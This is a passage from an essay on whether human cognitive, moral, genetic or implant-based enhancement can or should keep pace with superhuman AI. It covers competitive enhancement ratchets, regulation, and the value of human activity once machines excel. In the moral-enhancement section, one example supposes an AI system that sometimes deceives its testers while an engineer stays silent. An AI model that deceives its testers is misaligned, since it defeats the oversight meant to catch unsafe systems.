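More able people might also build superhuman AI sooner. A better memory would be at least as useful to the engineers who develop AI as to the researchers who study its dangers, and the engineers' employers could probably pay more for it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that cognitive enhancement would hasten both kinds of work but would favour research on controlling AI, because people have to solve that problem by foresight, before they can learn from mistakes. His argument is plausible, but it doesn't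 account for the possibility that AI companies would adopt the enhancement first.

### Better moral judgement

Some philosophers think people need better motives more than greater intelligence. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about their relatives and neighbours, discount the distant future and feel little more for a million victims than for a few. Modern technology lets a few people do enormous harm, and harming is usually much easier than helping. Persson and Savulescu therefore recommend research into biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside ordinary moral education.

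Persson and Savulescu had weapons of mass destruction and climate change in mind when they argued for moral enhancement, but their argument applies easily to AI. An engineer who discovers that a new system sometimes deceives its testers may understand the danger and still keep quiet because her company is about to launch the product. To speak up, she needs courage or more concern for strangers than for her bonus, not a higher IQ. In an earlier article, Persson and Savulescu had warned that cognitive enhancement without moral improvement could make the world more dangerous by increasing the number of people able to build terrible weapons.

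No drug is known to make people reliably morally better, and it is hard to decide what better would mean. Kahane and Savulescu give the example of serotonin, which affects people's aversion to harming others. A stronger aversion might stop a company's managers from releasing a risky system, but it might also stop a government from using force against a group building one.

The philosopher John Harris objects that moral enhancement could take away people's freedom to do wrong, and that choosing well has little merit for someone who could not choose badly. This objection is weaker against changes like Bill's brain implant, which helped him resist his prejudices but still required effort from him.

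A more practical difficulty is getting the right people to take part. Cognitive enhancement could help even if few people had it, because one enhanced researcher who solves a safety problem can publish the answer for everyone to use. Moral enhancement would have to be more widespread, because if nine AI companies had morally enhanced managers and the tenth did not, the tenth could still release a dangerous system. People with the worst motives would also be the least likely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that the people who would have to develop and use moral enhancement wisely need it themselves.

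### The cyborg horse and a halt to AI development

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares use the analogy of a cyborg horse to argue that enhancement could not keep pace with AI even with an early start. In their view, an engineer who began work on the horse twenty years before the first mass-market car would still have lost to the car, because a designer starting from scratch can choose whatever parts go fastest, while the engineer has to keep the horse alive and work around its legs and lungs.

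An AI developer can add computers, change the design and start again, but a surgeon or geneticist has to improve a brain without damaging what it already does. Yudkowsky and Soares add that progress in enhancement might benefit AI first. If scientists began to decode how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might copy the idea before biologists had turned it into a treatment.

The figures for drugs and embryo selection support the analogy, and so do the limits on what an implant could send to and from the brain. But people can still decide whether to build superhuman AI, a choice horses never had about cars. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this difference. They want humanity to augment itself and think smarter people might find a way out of the danger, but they insist that enhancement is "no substitute for putting a halt to AI R&D".

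In Kitamura's model, the more slowly AI improves, the longer a given increase in human ability delays AI's overtaking people. If AI took ten years to double in ability, making people 50% more able would delay this by nearly six years. If a halt stopped AI improving altogether, any gain would be permanent. People could then use their improved abilities to work out how to build AI safely, instead of trying to outpace it.

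A halt to AI development would have to be long if it relied on embryo selection. If couples began choosing embryos in 2028, the first children would reach their mid-twenties in the early 2050s, and ordinary researchers would have had about 25 years to work on the problem by then. To take invented numbers, 1,000 researchers would do 25,000 years of work in that time, and making each of them 10% more productive from the start would add the equivalent of 2,500 years. Most of the benefit in this example comes from the extra time.

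This calculation will not convince someone who thinks the problem is too hard for anyone alive, because more years of work by people who cannot solve it may achieve nothing. That person would care most about the few exceptional minds at the top of the human range, and would be tempted to go beyond it through iterated embryo selection. Agar makes an exception for having posthuman children if nothing else could prevent the apocalypse. He would want to know whether anything else could, and people would have time to find out during a halt.

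### Enhancement supplied by AI

A transhumanist can accept that radical human enhancement would come after superhuman AI and still look forward to it. An AI system that was better than any human at biology and surgery might develop enhancements that people would have taken centuries to invent. Kurzweil expects this order, with human-level AI arriving before anyone connects brains to the cloud.

If this is right, it weakens the case for enhancing people in a hurry. If superhuman AI turns out to be safe and its owners share what it can do, someone who refused an implant in 2027 could get a much better one later and avoid years of surgery and outdated hardware. If AI turns out to be hostile and far more capable than people, an early implant or an extra 7 IQ points would not save anyone. Hurrying helps only if slightly more capable people could change which of these outcomes happens, which is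 the reason Yudkowsky and Soares give for augmentation. That is a reason to enhance people who work on AI safety and policy, but not a reason for translators or nurses to rush.

Defenders of early merging can answer that the owners of superhuman AI might not share it. Musk worries about a single party monopolising intelligence, and a company that controlled the only source of radical enhancement could sell it to a few people or withhold it from its critics. But an early implant would also come from a company, which would control its software. Rules about who owns AI and who can use its discoveries would address the worry more directly and would also protect people who never wanted an implant.

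The prospect of AI-supplied enhancement may also give some people a reason to want AI developed faster. A woman of 80 with heart failure has little to gain from a headband or from genetic enhancement of her grandchildren, but she might live decades longer if a superhuman system cured her disease soon enough. She could reasonably want faster progress even at some risk to herself. But her grandchildren would share that risk, and they have much more life to lose. On Agar's view, a separate machine could also provide the cure without radically enhancing her.

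People who waited for a superhuman system to offer them radical enhancement would face a new problem, because human scientists might be unable to check how the enhancement worked or what it would do to a person's values. Schneider's question of whether someone survives merging with AI would also remain, and people would have to decide how far to trust an answer from the system that proposed the operation.

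## How competition could push moderate enhancement towards radical enhancement

Today's drugs and embryo selection offer gains small enough for Agar to accept, but a society that took one moderate step after another could end up far beyond the human range. Brennan thinks people could choose this path and follow it safely. Competition could also push people to take it even if none of them wanted to.

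### Repeating moderate steps over generations

Brennan points out in *Weak transhumanism* that Agar's objections concern adults who grow up unenhanced and then change enormously. He imagines a society that makes one moderate improvement, waits until it seems normal, and then makes another. After enough generations the result would look radical to anyone alive now. He sets three conditions so that no individual goes through a radical change:

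1. A new enhancement must have only a moderate effect compared with the person's own baseline.
2. The baseline is the person's level at the age of two or later.
3. Some enhancements must take place before birth or in early childhood.

The third condition matters because a child born ten generations from now might need all the earlier enhancements as well as the newest one. Receiving them all at once would radically change an adult, who could lose existing commitments, but a baby has no commitments yet.

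These conditions protect each person's identity, but they don't limit the gap between parents and children. A radical enhancement in the womb would satisfy all three, because the child's baseline at age two would already include it. Brennan limits the gap with a separate rule that each generation may add only a moderate step. He thinks society should stop if only radical enhancements are left to try.

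The process would be slow. If each generation became 20% more able than the last, doubling human ability would take about four generations, or roughly a century. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 1,000 at the same rate would take about 14 generations. In one version of Kitamura's model, AI doubles in ability every year, so Brennan's plan would not help anyone keep pace with AI. Brennan admits that most transhumanists alive today would not get radical enhancement from his plan.

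The plan answers much of Agar's case, because each generation could imagine the next small step and nobody would suddenly become indifferent to her own past. It works less well for people who refuse enhancement. Brennan compares them to the Amish, who shun much modern technology, and accepts that they would fall behind. He argues that nobody gave every person a veto over mobile phones, and that his plan at least calls for a democratic decision at every stage. People who later changed their minds could catch up, but only through the sudden, radical change that Agar warns about. Brennan would allow this after careful assessment and consent, as some countries allow assisted dying, and writes that such a person could choose to "psychologically euthanise" themselves.

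Agar also accepts that humanity as a whole would lose something. People today care much more about the history of *Homo sapiens* than about that of *Homo erectus*, and radically enhanced people might feel as little connection to us. English has similarly changed so much that few people can now read *Beowulf* without training, though every generation of speakers understood its grandparents, and most English speakers don't regard the change as a tragedy. Agar's main argument concerns what is good for the person who changes, so it gives him little reason to object to a loss that no individual undergoes. Someone alive today could still prefer descendants who would understand her, but that is a much weaker objection than the claim that enhancement would harm them.

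Brennan relies heavily on each generation's freedom to stop. He thinks spacing the steps a generation apart would keep society from coming to depend on enhancement. But a generation may be unable to stop if its members, or their countries, are competing with one another.

### Why rivals enhance when both would rather not

Suppose two junior lawyers, Amira and Ben, are competing for one promotion. A drug would let either of them work longer hours, but it disturbs sleep and strains the heart. The table gives invented scores for how well each outcome would suit them, with Amira's first.

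| | Ben refrains | Ben enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **Amira refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Amira enhances** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben refrains, Amira does better by taking the drug, because she scores 4 instead of 3. If Ben takes it, she still does better by taking it, because she scores 2 instead of 1. The same is true for Ben, so both take the drug and score 2, although both would prefer that neither took it, which would give them 3 each. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, describes competition over enhancement as this kind of collective action problem, in which individually rational choices lead to a result that everyone wants to avoid.

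The process is a ratchet because neither lawyer can safely stop taking the drug. If Amira stops while Ben continues, her score falls from 2 to 1. When a stronger drug comes out, they face the same choice again from a worse position. Each new drug might be only slightly stronger than the last, and because it is hard to say where moderate enhancement ends, it would be harder to agree on a place to stop.

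Rivals who expect to meet again have a better chance of holding back. Suppose Amira and Ben compete in round after round, and after each round there is a probability δ that there will be another. Each agrees to refrain for as long as the other does. Someone who keeps the agreement scores 3 every time, while someone who breaks it scores 4 once and 2 from then on. Keeping it pays if:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2

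With these scores, restraint is stable if there is at least an even chance of another round and each side can see what the other has done. Two firms or two governments might be able to monitor each other, but thousands of parents who each make one private decision about an embryo could not.

### Advantages that depend on being ahead

The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" in the 1970s for things whose value depends on how a person ranks against others. Height is partly a positional good. A tall woman can see over a crowd, but if everyone grew by ten centimetres, she would see no better than before. Freedom from back pain is an absolute good, because it is worth just as much when everyone has it.

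An enhancement can bring both kinds of benefit, and the lawyers' scores depend on the mixture. Let a be the absolute benefit of an enhancement, c its cost to the user in money and health, and p the advantage that a person gains by having it when a rival does not. Suppose the rival loses the same amount p. Starting from a score of 3, the outcomes are:

- One person enhances: 3 + a − c + p for that person, and 3 − p for the rival.
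- Both enhance: 3 + a − c each.

The lawyers' table results when p is 2 and the drug's cost exceeds its absolute benefit by 1. Each person has a reason to enhance if a + p is greater than c. Both end up worse off if a is less than c. The ratchet therefore traps people when:

a < c < a + p

If two people both enhance, both gain when the absolute benefit outweighs the drawbacks, even though neither pulls ahead. If the positional benefit is small, neither has much reason to take a drug whose drawbacks outweigh its absolute benefit. The most harmful kind of enhancement, such as a hormone treatment that makes healthy children taller, has a large positional benefit and a small absolute one.

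Superhuman AI could change these scores by making some human contests matter less. This section assumes that people still care about beating one another.

### Parents and generations that go out of date

Parents could easily be caught in this ratchet, because they want their children to do well in schools and jobs with limited places. Sparrow adds that, unlike the lawyers, the children have to compete with younger children as well as with their own classmates.

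*Yesterday's Child* (Sparrow, 2019) considers gene editing, which must be done in the embryo to have large effects and cannot be redone later. If the technology improves quickly, children conceived in 2035 will have much better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and children conceived in 2040 will have better ones still. Parents would always have a reason to delay conceiving, because waiting would give their child better genes. Whatever year they chose, their child would soon be out of date.

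Sparrow expects that employers would compete for each new cohort for a few years and then prefer the next. Parents who had tried to give their child the best might see the attempt as a failure every time they met a younger child. Enhanced people could still feel superior to their elders, but he cites evidence that ranking below others distresses people more than ranking above others pleases them. In the earlier article, he estimates that the 20 or 30 years in which adults are now at the height of their powers relative to others could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties.

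He also thinks that obsolescence would blur the distinction between people and products. Everyone ages, but a phone becomes obsolete because a manufacturer has made a better one. People with outdated genes would become obsolete in the same way, because later children had been given better genes. Unenhanced people would be out of date too, even if only a minority of parents enhanced their children.

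This kind of competition does not require anyone to seek an advantage. Parents might choose a better memory for their daughter simply because it would be good for her. She would still fall behind people born ten years later and suffer for it in the job market. Sparrow thinks longer lives would make this worse, because people would spend more years with abilities inferior to those of the young.

All of this depends on how quickly enhancement improves. Sparrow doubts that progress will be fast, but assumes it for the sake of argument because enthusiasts rely on it. The bioethicist Owen Schaefer replies in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019) that slow progress is much more likely, because thousands of genetic variants influence a trait such as intelligence and researchers would have to wait until edited children had grown up to learn whether a change had worked. He also doubts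 that society could rank people by their enhancements, because a single gene can have several effects. For example, the edit that He Jiankui made to protect twin girls from HIV may also have made them more vulnerable to West Nile virus.

The figures for embryo selection support Schaefer so far. Even if the company that reported a stronger predictor in 2026 is right about its accuracy, a child selected with it would on average be less than 4 IQ points ahead of one selected with the best public predictor. Employers would not notice that difference, but parents might still pay for it, because the ratchet depends on how large they believe the gain is.

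Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, thinks Sparrow worries about the wrong technology. Robots and AI already make some human skills obsolete, a threat he finds "far more tangible, credible and immediate". He also doubts that enhancement would keep people competitive with machines, because the technology is still basic and is not improving quickly. If he is right, a parent who enhanced a child to secure her a career might have paid for an advantage over other children in work that machines had already taken over.

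### Workers and firms

Companies that could sell enhancements to both sides would have an interest in speeding up the escalation. Agar's *Will the decline of Surveillance Capitalism herald a new era* (University of Waikato, 2023) describes "enhancement capitalism", a possible successor to the business of collecting people's data and selling targeted advertising. Under it, investors would fund brain implants, gene editing and drugs marketed as improving thinking, and would easily find customers because people are too ready to believe in technological solutions to their problems.

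Agar worries more about false promises than about rivalry between workers. It might take decades to discover that a treatment sold as extending life did not do so, and by then its sellers would be rich. He adds that people who had carelessly changed their own natures might become unable to recognise the mistake. In the lawyers' game, such a mistake would mean that the cost c was higher than the lawyers thought, or that the benefit a was zero. Neither lawyer could safely wait for better evidence while the other was already taking the drug.

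Transhumanists defend morphological freedom, the right to modify one's own body as one wishes. In *Transcendent Conformity*, Alexander Thomas, a critic of transhumanism, thinks this ignores the society in which people make the choice. If workers who refused an enhancement could not compete, everyone with access to it would have to use it, and people would "transcend in order to conform". He believes that profit and war drive technology more than individuals' wishes do. In one of his examples, high-frequency trading, financial firms competed to trade faster until computers made deals too fast for anyone to supervise.

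The trading example also shows how competition can make enhancement unnecessary. The firms could buy faster computers instead of giving their traders faster brains. An employer who can get a task done by an AI system has little reason to press staff to take drugs or have implants for it. Thomas's argument applies best to work that still needs a person, such as surgery or driving in places that automated vehicles cannot manage.

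Employers and governments can remove the incentive to enhance workers without banning any particular enhancement. European Union rules, for example, generally limit a lorry driver to nine hours at the wheel a day, and a device in the cab records the time. Without this limit, a haulage company whose drivers took modafinil might promise faster deliveries than its competitors, but under it a driver who could stay alert for twenty hours would gain little. Limits on working hours protect people who refuse an enhancement as well as those who would have accepted it reluctantly.

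### Armed forces

Countries find it harder to agree on such limits because no authority stands above them. British and German defence planners wrote in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), which is not official policy, that countries may have to adopt these technologies or "risk surrendering influence, prosperity and security to those who will". They expected adversaries to accept fewer ethical and legal limits, suggested that armed forces might even be obliged to match what an enemy had done, and warned of a new arms race. A UK Strategic Command blog post (2021) compared augmentation with cyber warfare and said that falling behind in augmentation could be even more dangerous.

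Military history gives some grounds for concern. The Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* notes that soldiers have long used opioids and amphetamines to gain an advantage in battle. Soldiers are also less free to refuse than lawyers. The planners asked whether declining an augmentation would count as disobeying a lawful command, and doubted whether people trained to follow orders could consent fully voluntarily. Between 2021 and 2023 the United States discharged more than 8,000 service members for refusing a Covid-19 vaccine.

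The planners' near-term proposals were more ordinary, starting with better sleep, nutrition and monitoring. They divided human augmentation into optimisation, which improves people up to the limit of their biological potential, and enhancement, which goes beyond it. They placed gene editing and brain interfaces among the technologies that could have the largest effects but were least ready.

In Wavell Room's *Military Human Augmentation* (2025), the British Army surgeons Kirsty Milne and Neil Eisenstein reviewed the research and were sceptical even about the longer term. They reported almost no human studies of military uses for gene editing, implants or permanent tissue replacement, and they think such technologies are years or decades from use. Exoskeletons, wearable frames that help soldiers carry loads, are further ahead but can make walking harder, and many of the reported gains come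 from machines connected to an outside power supply. The surgeons also doubt that stronger soldiers would have changed the strategic situation in Iraq, Afghanistan or Ukraine.

The surgeons' best argument is their estimate that drones achieve a given military effect at a cost many orders of magnitude lower than augmented soldiers would. An army can mass-produce drones, and losing one does not kill its operator. The surgeons give no calculation, but the comparison is plausible for any augmentation that requires surgery. Governments that want to outdo their rivals will probably spend most of their money on machines, which would weaken the military pressure to enhance human bodies and strengthen the pressure to develop AI and drones. The surgeons acknowledge that cognitive augmentation may matter more than physical strength. If so, the people under most pressure to enhance themselves could be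 commanders and analysts who have to follow what the machines are doing.

Fear could still keep military research going, because a government that cannot see into a rival's laboratories may assume the rival is ahead and respond to a programme that does not exist. Inspections could reduce that fear, but brain-interface research can help both paralysed patients and pilots, so inspectors would struggle to tell a military project from a medical one.

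### What sport shows about enforcing a limit

Anti-doping rules are the most developed attempt to stop a competitive ratchet. Athletes know the rules in advance, testers can visit them without warning, and a ban can end a career. If a rule imposes a penalty F on anyone it catches, and the chance of being caught is q, the average penalty is qF. In the lawyers' game, a player who enhances is better off by 1 whatever the other does, so restraint becomes the better choice when:

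qF > 1

A one-in-ten chance of being caught would therefore require a penalty of more than 10, or ten times the gain from cheating.

Athletes who dope seem unlikely to be caught. In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 athletes at two events in 2011. Each athlete was randomly assigned either a harmless question or one about doping, so a "yes" didn't show that an individual had doped, but the researchers could still calculate the overall share. They estimated that about 44% of athletes at the World Championships in Athletics had doped in the past year. Only about 0.5% of the drug tests at the event were positive. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because some athletes may have misread the questions or answered carelessly, and others may have stopped taking drugs before the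 event. Even so, the tests probably missed most of the doping.

The cyclist Lance Armstrong won seven Tours de France before officials took away his titles for doping in 2012, relying mainly on testimony from teammates and others. Investors have since backed the Enhanced Games, a competition that allows doping and pays bonuses for world records.

The rules have probably still reduced doping, because an athlete who fears a test has to use smaller doses or stop earlier. But such rules are easier to enforce in sport than across a whole economy, because sport has a limited number of elite competitors, who agree to be tested as a condition of taking part. No company could test every applicant's brain chemistry, and few societies would want it to.

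### Gene editing and embryo selection in law

Most governments that have a policy on gene-edited babies forbid them. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) examined the policies of 106 countries and found 75 that prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, a few of them with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it. China imprisoned He Jiankui and later made such work a specific crime. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2025, three societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium.

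These bans have held fairly well, partly because editing an embryo takes a skilled laboratory and could injure the child. They may come under more pressure as the technique improves. Preventive, a start-up backed by Altman and others, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study embryo editing, which it says it wants to use to prevent disease. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules might allow embryo editing.

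Rules on embryo selection differ much more between countries. No federal law stops American clinics from helping parents choose embryos by predicted intelligence or height, and companies already sell such predictions. In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the fertility regulator has approved. But The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British couples had asked for their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to an American company to rank. The couples could get around the national ban even though the clinics followed the rules, because sending data abroad is easier than travelling there for treatment.

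Buying embryo selection abroad matters little while the gains are a few IQ points. It would matter much more if iterated embryo selection became possible, since parents could then buy radical enhancement abroad for the same reason.

Savulescu is more optimistic about regulation. In reply to Sparrow, he recalls his earlier argument that regulation could make enhancement promote justice and correct natural inequality. A government might pay for enhancement for the children who would otherwise be worst off. If every child received the same improvement, no parent would gain a positional advantage from it. Sparrow answers that equal access would not last. If better versions kept appearing, the state would have to upgrade the whole population every few years, and it could not upgrade enhancements made to embryos at all.

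He proposes that societies consider banning enhancements that people cannot update, if the harm from falling behind outweighs the absolute benefit. This rule is unusually clear, and it would cover embryo editing and perhaps implants that work only if surgeons fit them in childhood. But it would allow a headband or drug that people could replace every year, the kind of enhancement that could drive a ratchet fastest.

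### Genes or implants

A moderate may therefore have reason to prefer the genetic enhancements that Sparrow would ban. An edited gene changes a person once, so competition could push enhancement only one step per generation, which is close to Brennan's timetable. By contrast, a company could improve a digital implant with a software update, and its users would have to accept each update or fall behind within months.

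Agar's article on enhancement capitalism adds other reasons to distrust implants. He imagines a command to buy the latest Tesla that bypasses the brain's reasoning and targets its emotional centres, and political advertising aimed at the part that regulates fear. Nobody can hack an edited gene from a distance, and the company that made the edit would have no continuing access to the person's brain. Copying gene variants already found in some people would also usually keep a child within or near the human range, although combining thousands of them might not.

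Implants have an important advantage over genetic enhancement because an adult can decide whether to have one, whereas a child cannot consent to changes in her genes and would live with any mistake. But Sparrow points out that an implant can be hard to reverse. He imagines someone who never learns to read because a device gives her direct access to the internet. If the manufacturer goes out of business and the device stops working, she will be worse off than someone who never had it. A rule that new devices must leave their users able to manage without them would address this problem and make it easier to step back from the competition.

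### A right to remain unenhanced

Wang (2026), an industry analyst, claims that people have "the right to be purely human without mods", but offers no legal argument for it. Existing law provides parts of one. In most countries, doctors need an adult's consent before operating, and the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars most employers from using genetic test results in hiring.

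These protections stop other people from forcing an enhancement on someone, but they don't protect her from losing to an enhanced rival. An employer who is barred from looking at applicants' genes can still test their abilities and hire whoever does best. In the lawyers' table, the right to refuse guarantees only that Amira can stay unenhanced, which scores 1 if Ben enhances. To make refusal a realistic option, a government would have to raise that score, for example by providing a decent income for people who cannot compete or by reserving some jobs and contests for the unenhanced. Sport already divides competitors by age, weight and sex, so it could plausibly add a division for unenhanced athletes, but this would need the same tests that now miss so many athletes who dope.

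### Gains that don't depend on being ahead

The competitive ratchet is weaker for health because most of the value of being healthy doesn't depend on how healthy other people are. A man who recovers from asthma breathes just as well if his neighbour recovers too. Sparrow notes that successful therapy doesn't become obsolete the way enhancement does. A better treatment may replace an old one, but a patient who recovered with the old one is still healthy.

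Some health enhancements even help the people who don't have them. Amira's vaccination helps Ben if it makes her less likely to infect him, whereas her stimulant use harms him. The risk with vaccination is that too few people will get it, because each can rely on others to do so, and governments usually respond by encouraging it.

Longer life is harder to classify. Sparrow imagines people who expect to live to 110 resenting those who expect to live to 150. But few of them would choose to die at 80 to escape the comparison, so for most people the extra years probably outweigh the envy. Radical life extension could therefore spread without competition, just because people wanted it, and in that case moderates could not use the ratchet argument to oppose it.

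Intelligence is the most difficult case because it has large absolute and positional benefits. A cleverer doctor may save patients who would otherwise have died, but she may also have taken someone else's place at medical school. If a thousand applicants for a hundred places all improve equally, the same hundred will probably get in, and patients will have better doctors. The nine hundred who fail will still have gained something if they enjoy their sharper minds, but those who only wanted to become doctors will have accepted the risks of enhancement for little.

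## Whether human activity keeps its value when machines do it better

People might keep much of what they value in an activity when a machine does it better, just as a rejected medical school applicant can still enjoy a sharper mind. If so, they would have less reason to merge with AI to stay relevant.

How much value an activity keeps when machines do it better depends on why people do it. Two friends play chess for the sake of playing. A grandmother knits a jumper for her grandson, who could buy a warmer one for less but treasures hers because she spent her evenings on it. A radiologist studies a scan to find out whether the patient has cancer. A mathematician proves a theorem because other people can use the result, she wants to understand why it is true, she enjoys the search, and she hopes to be first.

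| Activity | What a better machine can supply | What people can still have | What people may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess game between friends | Stronger moves | The contest itself | Little, unless someone cheats |
| Hand-knitted gift | A warmer, cheaper jumper | The giver's time and attention | Little |
| Cancer diagnosis | A more accurate answer | Explaining the result and comforting the patient | The radiologist's skilled work and the credit for it |
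| Mathematical proof | The theorem, and perhaps a clear explanation | Understanding it and working it out for oneself | Being the first to know |

Medical diagnosis is the clearest case for preferring the machine. If a machine finds more cancers than a radiologist, with fewer false alarms, the patient should prefer it, however much the radiologist loves her work.

### Games and unnecessary obstacles

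In *The Grasshopper*, first published in 1978, the philosopher Bernard Suits (2005) defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golf fits his fuller definition. The player has a goal that anyone could describe without mentioning golf, which is to get a ball into a hole. Suits calls this the "prelusory" goal, meaning the goal that comes before the game (The Marginalian, 2026). The rules forbid the easiest way of reaching it, carrying the ball over and dropping it in. The golfer accepts the rules because without them there would be no game.

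This explains why a better machine doesn't spoil a game. Players have already turned down easy ways of reaching the goal. As the New Statesman (2019) notes, chess players don't wish they could move their rooks diagonally, and a mountain climber would refuse a lift in a helicopter. A chess program that finds better moves is another easy way, like the helicopter.

A machine does spoil the game if one player secretly uses it, because the opponent is then no longer playing the person across the board. Machines can also disappoint people who play for a reason outside the game, and Suits's definition doesn't remove that disappointment. A professional, for example, may want to be the best player there is, machines included, or to discover the best possible moves.

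### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess has become far more popular since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025, by its own count. These figures overstate the number of players, since many people hold several accounts or sign up and don't return. The growth does not show that strong programs helped, because the pandemic and Netflix's 2020 drama *The Queen's Gambit* also brought in many newcomers. But it does show that people did not stop playing once machines were unbeatable.

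Chess programs probably helped in some ways. Anyone with a phone can now have a game analysed for free, which once required a strong coach. Broadcasts show a program's estimate of who is winning, so a beginner can tell that a grandmaster has just blundered. People still mainly want to watch other people, though. The economist Philip Trammell doubts that a taste for human work will protect workers' incomes, but he accepts in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that people spend more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch programs. This fits Agar's claim that spectators care most about feats they can imagine attempting.

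Go, an older and more complex board game, is a less encouraging example. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee said at the time that its moves had made him question what he knew and want to study more. But he had wanted to be at the top, and in November 2019 he retired, saying that even if he became the number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated.

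Other professionals kept playing and improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each move with the program's own choice in the same position. The score for a move was:

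100% − (chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the human's move)

If the program's move gave a 52% chance of winning and the human's gave 49%, the human's move scored 97%. The researchers looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI.

The quality of Go play changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began leaving familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the move that took a game into new territory scored about 0.6 percentage points lower than other moves. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.1 points, because these novel moves had improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6. Gains of this size are small for a single move, but they can add up, since each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

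Players had apparently learned something about the game, not just memorised the program's moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, though by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that nobody could have prepared for. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations.

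The study compares periods, so something else that changed around 2016 could explain part of the rise. It also does not measure whether professionals enjoyed the game more. Still, it is good evidence that people can keep developing a skill after machines surpass them, and can use the machines to do it. The students in Turkey who relied on a chatbot did worse once they lost access to it. Go players have a reason to avoid that mistake because they must compete without help, so they have to absorb what they can from the program.

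### Credit for work that machines do

Employers adopt machines to remove obstacles, and a worker who kept some obstacles for the pleasure of overcoming them would soon lose customers. Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm call one result of this automation an achievement gap, in which people can no longer take credit for what their workplace produces.

They judge an achievement by four things: how valuable the outcome is, how far the person caused it other than by luck, how much she put into it, and whether she chose to do it. Automation usually weakens the first three but not the fourth. A radiologist whose hospital replaces her has no part in the diagnosis. If she stays on to maintain the equipment, her work supports the diagnosis, but she doesn't make it. If the system decides which patients to scan and she carries out its instructions, she contributes her labour but little of her judgement.

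People who direct machines keep more of the credit. An engineer who designs a car can be proud of it even if robots build it. But AlphaGo's programmers, who deserve credit for building the program, did not choose its moves, and some of the moves surprised them. Perhaps nobody deserves credit for the brilliant ones. As AI systems do more of the planning, even the people in charge may no longer be able to claim the achievement as their own.

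This argument shows that achievement is lost in particular jobs, but people could still achieve as much overall. A doctor who saves time on scans and uses it to persuade frightened patients to accept treatment has achieved something too. Danaher and Nyholm suggest responses including giving workers more independence, treating success as the team's, and leaving a human touch in the product, as when workers carve their own designs on machine-made furniture. They admit that good company at work may feel hollow to someone whose only task is stapling paper. Their most promising suggestion is that people look for achievements outside work.

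People can reasonably keep a task difficult for its own sake only when nobody else needs the result. A hospital that let a radiologist read cancer scans less accurately than a machine, to protect her sense of achievement, would put patients' health at risk.

### Mathematicians who wanted to discover something

Mathematics is harder to place on either side of that limit. Nobody dies if a theorem about prime numbers goes unproved for ten more years, but mathematicians don't think of their work as a pastime, because they want to find out what is true.

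AI systems now solve nearly all of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath test, so a doctoral student might spend three years on a question that a program settles in an afternoon. She can still read the proof and may come to understand the theorem better than she would have on her own. The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that his profession exists to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is not enough. By that standard, a machine proof that nobody understands leaves mathematicians with work to do. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, their computer had to check nearly 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians accepted the result but were dissatisfied, because it told them little about why the theorem was true.

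A weakness of this reply is that a system that can find a proof may also be the best at explaining it. Mathematicians would then understand results without discovering any, like the readers of enhanced scientists' explanations.

Suits anticipated the problem. In the utopia he imagines in his book, computers hold the answers to every scientific question, and people who long to investigate can do so only by choosing not to look up the answer, as they do with crosswords. They could still enjoy the search and the satisfaction of an insight that is new to them. But this would not satisfy a student who cares about being first, because somebody or something would already know the answer.

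Medical researchers are worse placed than mathematicians, who can still solve problems for pleasure when a machine already has the answers. A biologist who declined to look up a cure so that she could enjoy finding it would be leaving patients to die. If she works for the cure, she should be delighted that a machine has found it. If she also wanted to discover it herself, she has lost something real, but she has no good argument for getting it back.

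### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Mitchell complains in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that scholars of games mostly cite Suits only for his definition of a game. Suits's book makes a bolder claim, that if machines met every need, playing games would be the main thing left worth doing. Its hero, a talking grasshopper, worries that this world might end because people would come to think that lives spent on games were hardly worth living. They would persuade themselves that hand-built houses were better than those built by computers, and that solved problems needed solving again.

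In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that superintelligence arrives safely and that people use it well, so that human effort is no longer needed for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom separates two problems. Shallow redundancy is the loss of jobs, and Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could largely deal with it. Deep redundancy extends to what people do for themselves, because they would have no practical need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their bodies during sleep, or to study if an AI system could edit new knowledge into their brains.

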